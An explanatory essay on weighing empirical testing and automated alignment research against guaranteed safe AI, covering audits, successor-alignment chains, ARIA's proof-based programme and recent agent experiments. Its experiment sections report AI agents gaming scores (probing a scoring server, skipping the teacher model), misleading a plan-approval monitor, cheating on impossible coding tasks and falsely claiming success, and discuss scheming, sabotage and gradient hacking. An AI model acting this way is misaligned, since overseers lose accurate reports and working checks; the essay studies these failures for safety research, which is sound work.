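# When to shift AI safety effort toward guaranteed safe AI: evidence, lead times and the value of early funding

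## Testing an AI system and proving it safe

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Before releasing a capable model, a company needs some way to judge whether that work has succeeded. The leading companies currently test the model by watching how it behaves in many situations and inferring how it will behave in use. A smaller group of researchers wants a mathematical proof of safety before anyone gives a powerful system a high-stakes job. Laboratories, governments and philanthropic funders have to divide people and money between these two approaches, and the sensible split depends on how reliable testing remains as models grow more capable.

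### Judging a model by its behaviour

Developers train a large language model rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters until the model's outputs score well, but it produces no design document that an engineer could check the model against. Developers therefore study the finished model from the outside, through tests, audits and monitoring, and to a limited degree from the inside, by examining its internal activity as it produces outputs. Empirical verification means judging a model safe on this kind of evidence, without a proof.

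Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies heavily on automated auditing, as Jan Leike (2026) describes in *Alignment is not solved*. An auditing agent, itself an AI system, receives a scenario to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model being tested can avert only by harming people. The agent tries to draw the model into misbehaving, and a separate judge model scores the transcript. Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, calls the method very imperfect but the best alignment metric available. It has been useful in practice. After Anthropic added training data and prompts aimed at "agentic misalignment" (harmful actions a model takes while working on its own), the measured rate fell to roughly zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and stayed there.

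An audit score is evidence about a sample of situations, but the developer wants to know how the system will behave in all the others. Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes two ways to find out. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can read the book, which is an output-focused check, or ask who wrote it and how, which is a process-focused check. For an AI system, the process-focused question is how its behaviour will generalise from tasks where people can check the work to tasks where they cannot. Experiments on how models generalise and tools for reading their internals can help answer that question, but both still require someone to make a final judgement.

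### Having AI systems align their successors

All this takes skilled researchers, who are scarce. The Transformer article *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* gives an estimate of about 100 people working full-time on catastrophic AI risk when OpenAI introduced GPT-1, and six times as many by 2025. If AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI while alignment research still moves at the pace of a few hundred people, it will fall behind.

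OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), which Leike wrote with John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu while he worked there, proposed a way round the shortage. The three aimed to build a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can, and to let that system look for the methods, since they did not expect to find one that would work for AI of any capability. They planned to train models on human feedback, then train models to help people evaluate work that is too hard to evaluate unaided, and then train models to do the research. As models took over the research, people would spend more of their time reviewing it. The plan rested on their belief that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. On one summarisation task, people given AI-written critiques found 50% more flaws.

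Carlsmith gives the most careful argument for this plan. Following Leike, he uses "alignment MVP" (for "minimum viable product") to mean AI labour that safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An alignment MVP cannot be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself count as one. So if people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an MVP first, and would then have fast expert help with the rest. They might also be able to build an MVP unaided but nothing beyond it.

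The argument ranks the two projects but doesn't establish whether either is feasible. A lot depends on how much of the difficulty is in the first step. One limitation OpenAI listed in 2022 was that the least capable models able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if not properly aligned, in which case the help would come too late. Carlsmith thinks the MVP is considerably easier than the full problem, but acknowledges that others disagree.

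The plan forms a chain over several generations of models. Researchers test model A and decide whether it is trustworthy enough for alignment work. If it is, model A helps to design the training and tests for a more capable model B. The researchers combine the test results with everything else they know in an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely B is to be dangerously misaligned. If that judgement is favourable, B takes over A's work and starts producing the evidence about model C.

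Small error rates add up along such a chain. As an illustration, if each handover had an independent 5% chance of passing a misaligned model, the chance of at least one such failure over ten handovers would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment lacks the safe feedback loops that let later work in most sciences catch many earlier mistakes.

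Parts of the plan are already in operation. Leike reports that Claude now writes almost all the research code for alignment work at Anthropic and does most of the transcript reading. A 2026 post on Anthropic's alignment blog describes automated researchers, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that each work on one alignment failure at a time. The agent searches the literature, proposes a fix, trains the target model for about half an hour on a single processor, checks the result against safety benchmarks and tries again. Anthropic chose this work partly because success can be measured with a benchmark instead of judged by a fallible person. OpenAI's effort covers AI research in general. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) states the aim of safely building an automated AI researcher, and Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports a target date of March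 2028. The "intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Leike is optimistic about where this leads, but he regards the alignment of systems beyond human level as unsolved. He describes present-day alignment as work "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He expects this to remain true of a human-level automated researcher, because its work would fall within its overseers' expertise. There is also no agreed standard for deciding when a model is fit to do alignment research. When Transformer's reporter asked alignment researchers which test or checklist they use, they said they had none.

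### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 seventeen researchers proposed a different basis for trusting an AI system, which they called guaranteed safe AI. They included David Dalrymple (known as davidad), the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with specialists in formal verification, which means proving that a program or circuit has a stated property. Dalrymple later launched a research programme on the idea at ARIA, a British public funding agency. Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen, now directs the programme. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) quotes Dalrymple on its aim of providing the kind of assurances people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

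Under this approach a developer deploys a system only with a checkable, quantitative guarantee, and three components produce it. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable, for instance an upper limit on the probability of some harm. The verifier is the procedure that checks a proof, or a certificate that does the job of one, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model. Write M for the world model, π for the AI system, H for the harm and ε for the highest probability of it that anyone will accept. The verifier then has to establish that

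P_M(H | π) ≤ ε.

The subscript carries much of the meaning. The probability is the one that M assigns, so the guarantee is only as good as M.

The 2024 proposal grades each of its three components, the world model, the specification and the verifier, on a scale. World models range from none at all, through a simulator learned from data that nobody can read, to a causal model that people can audit, and finally to a model proven faithful to the laws of physics. Specifications range from nothing explicit, through narrow formal rules for one setting, to a complete statement of what everyone would want, which no one knows how to write. Verifiers range from an informal look at some test results, through a statistical bound computed from many tests, to a formal proof. Ordinary testing of a language model ranks near the bottom of all three scales. A high grade on one scale does not make up for a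 low grade on another. For example, a flawless proof about an unreadable simulator inherits all the simulator's mistakes.

### A worked example: standby power on a grid

ARIA names balancing electricity grids as one possible use and notes that balancing Britain's grid cost £7 billion in 2022/3. In a much-simplified example with invented figures, an AI controller decides each hour how much spare generating capacity a region keeps on standby. Standby capacity is expensive, so a good controller keeps little of it, but keeping too little causes a blackout.

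In the world model, the shortfall in each hour is the demand that the scheduled power stations fail to meet. It follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. A blackout occurs when the shortfall exceeds the standby capacity. The safety specification requires the probability of a blackout in any one year to be at most 1 in 1,000.

A year has 8,760 hours, and the chance of at least one blackout in a year is at most the sum of the hourly chances, even if bad hours cluster. An hourly chance of at most 0.001 ÷ 8,760, or about 1.1 in 10 million, is therefore enough. A normally distributed quantity exceeds its mean by more than 5.2 standard deviations about once in 10 million draws, so with 520 megawatts on standby, the yearly chance of a blackout is at most about 0.00087, which is within the limit. The proof must still show that the controller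 software schedules at least 520 megawatts for every input it can receive.

If the controller is a large neural network, that last step may be very hard to prove directly. Engineers can avoid this by putting a small program between the network and the grid. The program lets through any schedule with at least 520 megawatts on standby and replaces every other schedule with a safe default. The proof then has to cover only the small program and the default, however opaque the network is. ARIA calls a component with this role a "gatekeeper", though the one ARIA has in mind is itself an AI system.

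The operator could instead try to establish the same limit by testing alone. If the controller runs for n years without a blackout, and the years are independent and alike, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the risk is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 years without a blackout. A simulator can cover 3,000 years quickly, but it is also a world model, so the test results hold only relative to that model.

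The proof also has a weakness, because it assumes a standard deviation that may be wrong. If the true value is 120 megawatts rather than 100, the same 520 megawatts gives a yearly bound of about 0.064, some sixty times the limit, even though no step of the proof contains an error.

### What each approach gives grounds to believe

When an AI system behaves acceptably in thorough tests, its developer has inductive evidence that it will do so in future use. Testing examines the actual system, including features that nobody thought to put into a mathematical model, and it works for tasks that nobody can specify formally, such as giving honest research advice. The evidence is weaker when the situations that matter are rare or differ from the tests, or when the system can distinguish tests from real use.

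A proof lets the developer make a stronger but narrower claim than testing does. It shows that the probability of the named harm stays below the stated number in every situation the world model allows, including those no one tried. That step is deductive, and anyone with the verifier can repeat it. Dalrymple wants this because, as ARIA quotes him, "when stakes are high, promising test results aren't enough". But the 100-megawatt figure in the example could only have come from records of past demand and breakdowns. Guaranteed safe AI therefore still needs empirical evidence, in this case about power stations and weather rather than the inside of a neural network. For a grid that is much better, because engineers have decades of records. For an AI system that does alignment research, it is much less clear what the corresponding records or the harm H would be.

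The supporters of the two approaches are not opposed camps. Carlsmith is most hopeful about automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or by formal methods, and Dalrymple's programme set out to use general-purpose AI to build the systems that come with guarantees. What they compete for is the next researcher and the next million pounds. Whether to move those from testing towards proof depends on three questions:

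1. Is empirical verification failing, along with the automated alignment research that depends on it, or likely to fail before models become dangerous?
2. Would guaranteed safe AI do better in the particular places where testing fails?
3. Could its tools be ready in time, given how long they take to build and how late a clear answer to the first question may come?

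## What a stall in automated alignment research would look like

The plan to have each generation of models help align the next depends on a steady flow of better training methods and better tests. If the AI agents doing this work stopped producing anything useful, a laboratory would have reason to move people and money to another approach. But alignment research can fall short in several ways, and some call for more effort or time rather than a different method.

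### When more research stops helping

Automated alignment research has stalled when more of it no longer gives a laboratory justified confidence in its next model. A laboratory has that confidence when a calibrated overall safety assessment puts the model's risk below the limit the laboratory has set. Bowkis and colleagues require the assessment both to show low risk and to be calibrated. Calibrated means that if a laboratory gave many models a 2% chance of being misaligned, about 2% of them would turn out to be misaligned.

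Automated alignment research succeeds once its evidence can justify a risk estimate at or below the laboratory's limit. It has stalled if the lowest estimate the evidence can justify levels off above that limit, so that repeatedly doubling the agents' work does not lower the estimate. The same research can therefore be stalled for a laboratory that accepts a risk of 1% and adequate for one that accepts 5%.

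Slow progress is not a stall by the definition, because R(L) is still falling and will eventually cross the limit. Suppose the justified risk is 5% and the limit is 1%. If each doubling of the work halves the risk, the laboratory needs about five times as much work. If each doubling removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, it needs about 40,000 times as much, and would be right to treat this as a stall.

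Agents may also make progress only on problems with a clear measure of success. This becomes a stall if the remaining problems are enough to keep the risk above the limit.

Alignment research can also fall behind capabilities while advancing steadily. If a company finishes a new model every four months and needs six months to align each one, it falls two months further behind with every generation, and after six generations it is a year behind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a version of this worry. The agents in the paper could test a fix in half an hour, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Alignment would then keep improving, but more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. A pause in capabilities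 work would let alignment research catch up in this case, but in a stall it would help only if someone used the time to try a different approach.

A stall in automated research also does not show whether people could do better. If human researchers are still making progress where the agents are stuck, the laboratory should hire more people. The case for moving to guaranteed safe AI is stronger when people and agents are stuck on the same problem.

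### Visible and hidden stalls

Bowkis and colleagues describe an outcome in which agents and people together find no way to align the next model and know that they have failed. This visible stall is a setback, but the laboratory can withhold the model and look for another method.

They worry more about a second outcome, in which the research contains systematic errors that nobody detects. The laboratory's estimate of the risk then falls below r, while the estimate justified by the evidence stays above r. This is a hidden stall, and the laboratory releases the model. It can happen even if every agent makes an honest effort, because people can misjudge the work or combine sound results wrongly. An agent that sabotaged the research without being caught would cause the same kind of stall.

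A hidden stall looks like success to the researchers involved, so a funder who waits for them to report that they are stuck will respond only to a visible stall.

### Problems that come with a score

Anthropic has run two large experiments on automated alignment research, both on problems where a computer can score the result. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) concerns weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI system too capable for people to supervise directly. The question is how much of its ability the strong model keeps after training on the weak model's flawed answers.

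The measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. If w is the weak teacher's accuracy, c the accuracy of the strong model when it learns from correct answers, and s its accuracy when it learns from the weak teacher by the method under test, then

PGR = (s − w) / (c − w).

A score of 0 means the strong model is no better than its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's final accuracy. For example, if w were 60% and c were 80%, a method that reached 70% accuracy would score 0.5.

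Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods on a task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Their best score for performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23. Anthropic then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy had its own workspace and a vague suggestion of where to start, and could share findings on a forum and get scores from a server. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000. Both models in the test were small. The teacher had half a billion parameters and the student had four billion.

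The agents' best method also worked on tasks they had not used to develop it, with a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. One of the leading ideas failed to transfer to a production model, the test that matters most for the safety of real products. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe trying it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. Accuracy rose by half a percentage point, which was within the noise, although the idea had scored 0.78 on the small models. They suspect they failed to draw a strong enough signal out of the larger model, and they tested only this one idea.

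The agents also tried to game the score. On mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and skipped the teacher. On coding, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge and read off the results. Others worked out correct answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but none of the researchers had predicted the tricks. Some shortcuts on mathematics and coding also worked on the harder test questions that the researchers had set aside to catch shortcuts. The 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated too, because the agents could submit as often as they liked.

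None of this amounts to a stall. A visible stall would require the production failure to persist after agents had tried many ideas directly on production models, with changes in accuracy staying within the noise even as the agents worked for more hours. A hidden stall would look like the 0.97 result if nobody had detected the cheating. Researchers could take the score as evidence that weak supervisors can train strong models safely, when the agents had found a way around the supervision.

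Anthropic's second experiment, from August, was closer to the everyday work of correcting a model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues set five of the automated researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work in parallel on each of ten alignment failures, for up to 48 hours. Each failure had three to five public benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. The team combined these scores with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scored zero. They also rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and barred the automated researchers from copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

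*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the first publication of this work, gives the results for each failure. The table shows the share of the gap that the best method closed on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve their scores on, and the size of the larger model on which Chen and colleagues then tried a leading method.

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Size of target model (billions of parameters) | Share of gap closed | Larger model tested |
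| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the user's goal | 2 | 96% | 2 times the size |
| Deception | States what it knows to be false under pressure | 2 | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it is processing | 2 | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 3.8 | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 7 | 60% | 2 times |
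| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | 3.8 | 57% | 3.7 times |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert action for needless advantage | 3 | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source does not support | 3 | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 7 | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's mistaken belief | 2 | 26% | 2 times |

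For each failure, Chen and colleagues held out one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method beat the untrained model on this benchmark in all ten cases, and the gains carried over to the larger models. The trained models also did better on almost every failure in conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing tool. Nobody had used these audits to choose the methods, though how far such audits can be trusted is a separate question.

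For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the ten failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for the average human proposal, but their best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues therefore take the results as support for having agents search for methods and people refine what they find. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no measurable difference.

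The monitor found less cheating than in April, flagging 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the system that approved its plans.

Another test resembles one step in a process where each model aligns its successor. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which is a striking result for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

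The agents closed only a quarter of the gap on sycophancy in more than 200 attempts, but this may be due to the set-up, since they had a very small model and half an hour of training per attempt. It would start to look like a stall if the figure stayed near a quarter with longer training, larger models and many more agents, and if the remaining sycophancy were serious enough to keep the overall risk above the limit. For the chain of successors, the warning sign would be that each new generation closed a smaller share of the gap, and that giving agents more time did not reverse the decline.

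A small version of a hidden stall appeared in the August work. When agents improved a model against only one benchmark, the gains did not generalise. Chen and colleagues could see this because they had other benchmarks to compare. Without them, the rising score would have been the only evidence. Their revised title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which seems right.

### Problems without a score

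Much of alignment research has no score to measure progress, so someone has to decide which question to ask, what would count as an answer and when to abandon an idea. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on this kind of work. They took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not made public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running costs and a separate allowance of computing power to write a paper on each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

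The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, debugging hardware, running hundreds of experiments and surveying the literature. The reviewers also thought their initial hypotheses were sensible. But the agents were much worse at deciding what to do when an experiment failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped the ambitious ideas early and never started over. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had most of the same problems.

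This is thin evidence about alignment in particular, because there were only two papers and only one, on the personas that language models adopt, bears on alignment. The other was an ordinary machine learning paper about detecting changes in the data that reach a prediction system. The reviewers may have been biased, since they had their own approach to the question in mind and knew that an AI system had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But the reviewers criticized basic reasoning and the choice of data, and the agents' own reviewer raised many of the same points, so bias seems unlikely to explain the rejections.

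The result resembles a stall in one respect. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent despite instructions to use it, and Kirgis and colleagues expect that more time would have produced longer papers with the same central faults. Extra work added very little at that level of ability. But earlier trial runs with the model's extended reasoning switched off went even worse, so better agents may well do better. People had also written a serious paper on each question, which points to a weakness in the agents and gives no reason to think that empirical research itself is exhausted.

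In a stall, independent reviewers would keep rejecting the agents' answers to questions the safety assessment depends on. This would continue across several generations of models, and larger budgets would not help. If human researchers could not answer those questions either, the case for changing method would be much stronger.

The failures in this experiment were easy to see because the reviewers had spent months on the same questions. In one run, the agent tried several ways of building a detector, failed, and concluded that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". An agent assessing a new model could make a similar leap by finding no sign of misalignment and concluding that there is none. If no reviewer knew enough to object, this kind of mistake would lead to a hidden stall.

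### Rising scores and no answer about safety

The definition is hardest to apply to a laboratory whose benchmark scores improve every month. Judged by its output, the research is going well, but no one there can say whether the next model will be safer than the current one.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose a model has an 8% chance of being dangerously misaligned in a way that the benchmarks measure, and a 4% chance of being dangerously misaligned in a way that they miss. If the two cases don't overlap, the total risk is 12%. Each month, automated researchers halve the risk that the benchmarks measure. After four months that risk is down to 0.5% and the total to 4.5%. The scores are much better and the model is safer, but further work on those benchmarks cannot bring the total below 4%, so a laboratory with a limit of 1% will never reach it this way.

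The people in the laboratory cannot answer the question because, in practice, nobody knows that the second figure is 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures may be too rare or too new to have a benchmark. The unmeasured part may also grow as models become more capable. If it rose from 4% to 15% in the next model, that model would be more dangerous than the original even with perfect benchmark scores.

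Whether the research has stalled depends on whether the agents could make progress on the unmeasured part of the risk. Chen and colleagues suggest training a system to predict which new failures the next generation of models will show, using only what researchers know about the current one. The system would train on past generations, and each new model would test its predictions. If the predictions improved as agents put in more work, the unknown part of the risk would shrink, and the laboratory would merely have spent too long on the easy problems. If repeated efforts left the predictions no better than guesses, the research would have stalled, even if benchmark scores were improving.

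A laboratory that included the unknown part in its assessment would know that its research had stalled. A laboratory that left it out would report a risk of 0.5% after four months, well within its limit, and release a model whose true risk was nine times as high. We cannot tell these two laboratories apart from the April and August experiments, because both would have the same rising scores.

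## Alignment research that people cannot check

A laboratory can run all its experiments correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from them, for example by leaving unmeasured failures out of its risk estimate. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued that AI agents doing alignment research are likely to make such mistakes, and that reviewers will often miss them. They assume that the agents are not scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If they are right, honest agents and careful reviewers could still produce a convincing case for releasing a dangerous model.

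### Why alignment results need interpreting

Nobody can safely give a suspect model a real chance to do serious harm to see how it would behave. It is hard to judge in advance whether an idea is worth pursuing in either alignment or capabilities research, but good capabilities ideas eventually produce better benchmark scores, as *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* points out. The equivalent experiment in alignment would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence and observe the result.

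Alignment researchers therefore measure proxies, such as a model's answers on honesty tests, its internal activity, or the behaviour of a weaker model they have trained to have a flaw. Someone then has to judge how much each result reveals about the next model in real use. Chen and colleagues describe their own benchmarks as only proxies for misalignment in deployment.

Some of these judgements are much easier to check than others. Bowkis and colleagues, borrowing terms from Leike, call a task crisp if it has clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer, such as proving a theorem. A fuzzy task has no such criteria. For example, nobody can write down the exact rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but people do it well and an AI system can learn it from their answers. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, people's judgement is also systematically flawed.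 One example is deciding how much evidence an experiment on a deliberately flawed model provides about whether the next model is scheming.

A laboratory can reduce random errors in review by hiring more reviewers and averaging their opinions, but this doesn't help when the reviewers all make the same mistake. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed carried light waves. Physicists abandoned it only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the error because later experiments contradicted it. In alignment, the evidence that contradicts a shared error may come from the behaviour of a model that the laboratory has already released.

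Carlsmith is more hopeful, arguing in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that much alignment research looks like normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. The aether example also fits his view, since physicists did reach the right answer, though only eighteen years after the experiment. The disagreement is largely about how good the first judgement has to be. A laboratory that must decide on a release within months can't rely on a record built up over decades.

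Anthropic chose problems that a benchmark can score, which protects those tasks from flawed judgement. But The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* notes that most alignment problems are far less clearly defined. A person also still has to choose the benchmark and decide what a high score implies about a new model, and that decision is itself hard to supervise.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

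All of this applies to human research too. Bowkis and colleagues also give five reasons why they expect errors to be harder to find in AI-generated research.

Optimisation pressure concentrates the remaining errors where review is weakest, because training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves those they don't. There is some evidence of a similar effect with AI reviewers. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that reviewers' ratings can track real progress surprisingly poorly, partly because agents that cheat and overstate their work achieve less but look better. This is a practitioner's account of very hard tasks, not a controlled experiment. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) summarises adversarial tests by Jiang and colleagues in which AI reviewers accepted up to 82% of fabricated papers.

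Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a human reviewer might never check for it. Redwood Research found that AI reviewers were much more likely to miss cheating if nobody had told them what type to look for, and people can't easily warn a reviewer about a type of mistake that nobody has thought of.

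The third reason is that copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, because they share their weights, training data and training process. The blind spots of human researchers at different institutions are more varied. The fourth is that agents can produce far more results than people can, with more hidden connections between them, and reviewers under time pressure will check each one less carefully. Finally, a method for aligning a system far more capable than people may rest on arguments that people cannot follow at all. This reason is the most speculative, because nobody has yet seen such a method.

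Many AI errors are still easy to catch. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time. They also cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task 29% of the time. These false claims are obvious because any reported success on an impossible task must be wrong. A reviewer reading a report on whether a new model is honest doesn't know in advance which conclusion would be wrong.

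### Ten favourable papers

Even if every paper is sound, a laboratory can make a mistake when it combines them. Suppose it starts with even odds that a new model is scheming, and its agents write ten papers on the question, all of which come out favourable. Each paper was certain to come out favourable if the model is safe, and had a 50% chance of doing so if the model is scheming.

Let L be the probability that a scheming model would get ten favourable papers. A safe model gets them for certain, so from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

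P(scheming | ten favourable papers) = L / (1 + L).

If the papers are independent, L is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and the chance that the model is scheming falls to 1/1,025, or about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption about how models work, and that there is a 20% chance it is false. If it is false, the papers are uninformative and come out favourable whatever the model is like. Then

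L = 0.2 + 0.8 × 1/1,024 ≈ 0.201,

and the chance of scheming is 0.201/1.201, or about 17%. A laboratory that treated the papers as independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 170, although each paper was correct given its assumption.

| Number of favourable papers | Chance of scheming if the papers are independent | Chance of scheming if there is a 20% chance that a shared assumption is false |
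| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 5 | 3% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 17% |

After the first few papers, more research of the same kind reduces the risk by almost nothing, because all the papers rely on the same assumption. To get the risk below 1%, the laboratory would have to be about 99% sure of that assumption, however many papers it had.

Varying the assumptions would work better. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption had an independent 20% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would be about 5%. With five such assumptions and two papers on each, it would be about 1%. But this works only for assumptions that somebody has identified, and only if they don't fail together. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model learns to influence its own training. If a new model could do this,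 every paper that had ruled it out would become unreliable at once.

One commenter in the paper's online discussion compared the problem to the pricing of mortgage-backed securities before 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how defaults were correlated. Each model was reasonable given its data, but the combined position was disastrous when prices fell.

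Bowkis and colleagues consider several ways to combine evidence better, but all of them still require judgement. An agent could pick out the few papers that matter most, but the laboratory would have to trust its selection. Safety engineers use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how pieces of evidence depend on each other, but a network can't include a dependency that nobody has noticed. In AI debate, two systems argue and a person judges a single disputed step. This suits a chain of deductions, where one bad step invalidates the conclusion. A safety assessment combines many uncertain estimates, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no debate method that handles the correlations between them. A machine-checked proof would avoid the problem for any claim that can be stated formally, but few claims in a safety assessment can be today.

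### Whether reviewers would simply trust the work less

Another commenter objected that Bowkis and colleagues make reviewers sound too naive. People who delegate work normally allow for its lower reliability. Reviewers will notice some bad papers, realise there are more they haven't found, and give all AI-generated research less weight. Millions of AI-written papers might then move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main harm from unreliable research is lost productivity, and reviewers would mostly stay close to what they believed before.

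This is a good description of how careful people behave, and it makes the most naive version of the failure less likely. But the size and form of the discount matter. In the example, suppose a sceptical reviewer assumes that a scheming model would get a favourable result from each paper 75% of the time instead of 50%. Ten favourable papers then lower the reviewer's estimate of the chance of scheming to 5%, which is still too low. Forty lower it to about 1 in 100,000, while the correct figure is still 17%. Agents can produce enough papers to overcome any fixed discount on each one.

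The reviewer would have to limit how far the whole body of work could change the estimate, however large it grew. With the right limit, the laboratory would see that its risk was stuck at 17% and would not release the model. This is an improvement, because the lack of progress would no longer be hidden, but the laboratory would still have no way to align the model. The reply also doesn't explain how to find the right limit, which depends on how often the research contains serious errors that reviewers miss. Ordinary reviewing cannot reveal that rate.

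One respondent in the same discussion agreed that knowing how far to trust AI-generated research was probably a core problem. The respondent had been building an interface to show which assumptions and datasets different projects shared, but had not yet found a version useful enough to adopt. A third commenter, who verifies AI systems that control physical machines, thought part of the problem was easier than it looked. Engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered, and have methods for finding the ones they missed. The commenter conceded that these methods do not help with correlated evidence, and that the hardest cases are systems that behave differently when someone is measuring them.

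### Tests with planted flaws

The most direct way to learn how many errors reviewers miss is to insert known flaws into a set of research reports, give the reports to reviewers who don't know where the flaws are, and count how many they find. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a version in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team looks for them with AI help. An earlier proposal, from 2025, would have given faulty AI outputs to safety researchers, but its author set it aside and thought the design needed changing. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a blinded test of this kind on AI-generated alignment research.

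The closest published experiment, in *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), concerns machine learning in biology. The team took a paper that AI agents had written about predicting the effects of protein mutations. They used language models to propose errors, discarded those that were obvious or nearly impossible to find, and inserted the remaining 36. Eight machine-learning researchers then had an hour each to review the paper. Four had only the paper and its code, and could not use AI tools. The other four also had the agents' full research records and an AI auditor that could answer questions about them.

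Reviewers in the first group found an average of 0.25 planted errors each, or one for every four people. Reviewers in the second group, who had assistance, found an average of 3.5 each but still missed about 90% of the planted errors.

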